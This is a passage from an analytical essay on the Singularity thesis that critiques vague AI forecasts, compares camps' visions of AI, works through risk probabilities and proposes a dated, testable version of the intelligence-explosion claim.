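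The social singularity is also under-specified. Jedlička gives no measure of when a reaction is strong enough to count and says its timing is hard to predict. People's expectations may already have redirected AI by making it arrive sooner. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A race to build AI and a worldwide ban on it could both count as social singularities, so the concept doesn't help predict which will happen.

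Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev found a related weakness in three rival camps. Their study, *The Stories We Govern By*, treats each camp's vision of AI as a sociotechnical imaginary, the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for a shared picture of a desirable future. They analysed one text from each camp:

- MIRI's *The Problem*, for people who fear extinction;
- Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, for people who want AI to advance faster;
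- the research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute, for critics of present harms.

A comparison of texts from MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR covered what future each text imagines, who gains and loses, what part technology plays in history, and how much people can change. Each text presents AI's course as fixed unless readers adopt the remedy it proposes. MIRI wants a global "off switch", Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants communities to resist harmful systems and help design better ones.

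One text can't represent a whole camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their results a snapshot. They also chose texts that resemble manifestos, which are written to persuade and so tend to exaggerate how few choices remain. If they had used Christiano's writing, for example, the camp that fears extinction would have looked much less certain. MIRI's warning is conditional, so it still leaves people a choice.

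Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a broader study that supports their argument better. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four described AI as inevitable. A government that believes this has little reason to ask whether anyone should build it.

### Whether a warning needs a date

Müller himself defends vague warnings on the grounds that someone who thinks a Singularity unlikely may be wrong, and the possible harm is so great that it deserves discussion anyway. Similarly, Tokyo is right to enforce building codes even though seismologists can't say when the next great earthquake will strike.

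Deciding how much to do, and how soon, requires a rough date. A 50 per cent chance of disaster spread evenly over a century is about 0.7 per cent a year, which leaves time for decades of research. The same chance spread over ten years is 6.7 per cent a year and might justify emergency laws. If nobody can give even a rough probability, the defence starts to resemble Pascal's mugging.

Another reply is that AI could do great harm in several ways, so the case for caution doesn't depend on any one scenario. Suppose a sudden takeover, Kasirzadeh's collapse and Kulveit's slow loss of influence each have a 10 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 27 per cent. But they aren't independent, because all three require AI to become much more capable. If that has a 30 per cent chance, and each disaster then independently has a one in three chance, each still has a 10 per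 cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 21 per cent. This reply is a good defence of worrying about AI but a weaker defence of the Singularity thesis, because neither of the slower disasters needs an intelligence explosion.

Recent forecasters can also reply that they do attach dates to their claims. A 2025 survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them said 81 per cent and another quarter said 30 per cent. In November 2026 mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven. A careful forecaster would have specified beforehand how much human help an AI solution could involve.

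Experts' forecasts of AI progress in programming have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14 per cent on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

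Such results don't settle the larger dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. Both groups can expect test scores to rise and still disagree about whether better scores will lead to much faster research, so a useful test has to measure something on which they disagree.

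### Turning the slogan into a testable claim

"The Singularity is near" becomes testable if a believer in an intelligence explosion fills in the missing parts, for example like this:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Measure | How fast a company's models improve on well-specified tasks, compared with Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Threshold | Ten times that pace |
| Date | 31 December 2029 |
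| Refuting result | Independent evaluators with access to internal data find that no leading company has reached the threshold |
| Exemption | A law or treaty has limited the computing power used to train AI |

METR has used this measure once, and estimated a value of about 2 for October 2026. The threshold is similar to the tenfold speed-up in the 2023 survey, although that question concerned technology in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study with a lower threshold, in which six years of AI progress would take only two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20 per cent chance of happening within the next few years, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 per cent. Without the exemption, a believer could blame any failure on regulation.

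The date follows from assuming that the pace doubles every year. It would then reach 4 in October 2027 and 8 in October 2028, and pass 10 early in 2029. If AI has instead given research a one-time boost, the pace will stay near 2.

Measurements in October 2028, before the deadline, could distinguish the two possibilities. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure for 2026 were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With the same relative error, a true pace of 4 could look like anything from 2.6 to 6, which overlaps with the range of 1.3 to 3 for a steady pace of 2. A true pace of 8 would look like 5.2 to 12, which is entirely above that range.

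If the dated claim failed, that would also count against the general idea of an intelligence explosion. Suppose someone thinks the idea has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and that the claim has a 70 per cent chance of coming true if the idea is right and a 5 per cent chance if it is wrong. If the claim fails, their confidence in the idea should drop to 24 per cent. The failure would affect Kurzweil's forecast of a merger with machines in 2045 much less.

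Someone who predicts only that AI research will become very fast has predicted an intelligence explosion, but human affairs might still continue much as before. The Singularity thesis also needs a claim about the world outside the laboratory, such as that by 2040 world output will be doubling within five years, compared with about 20 years now.
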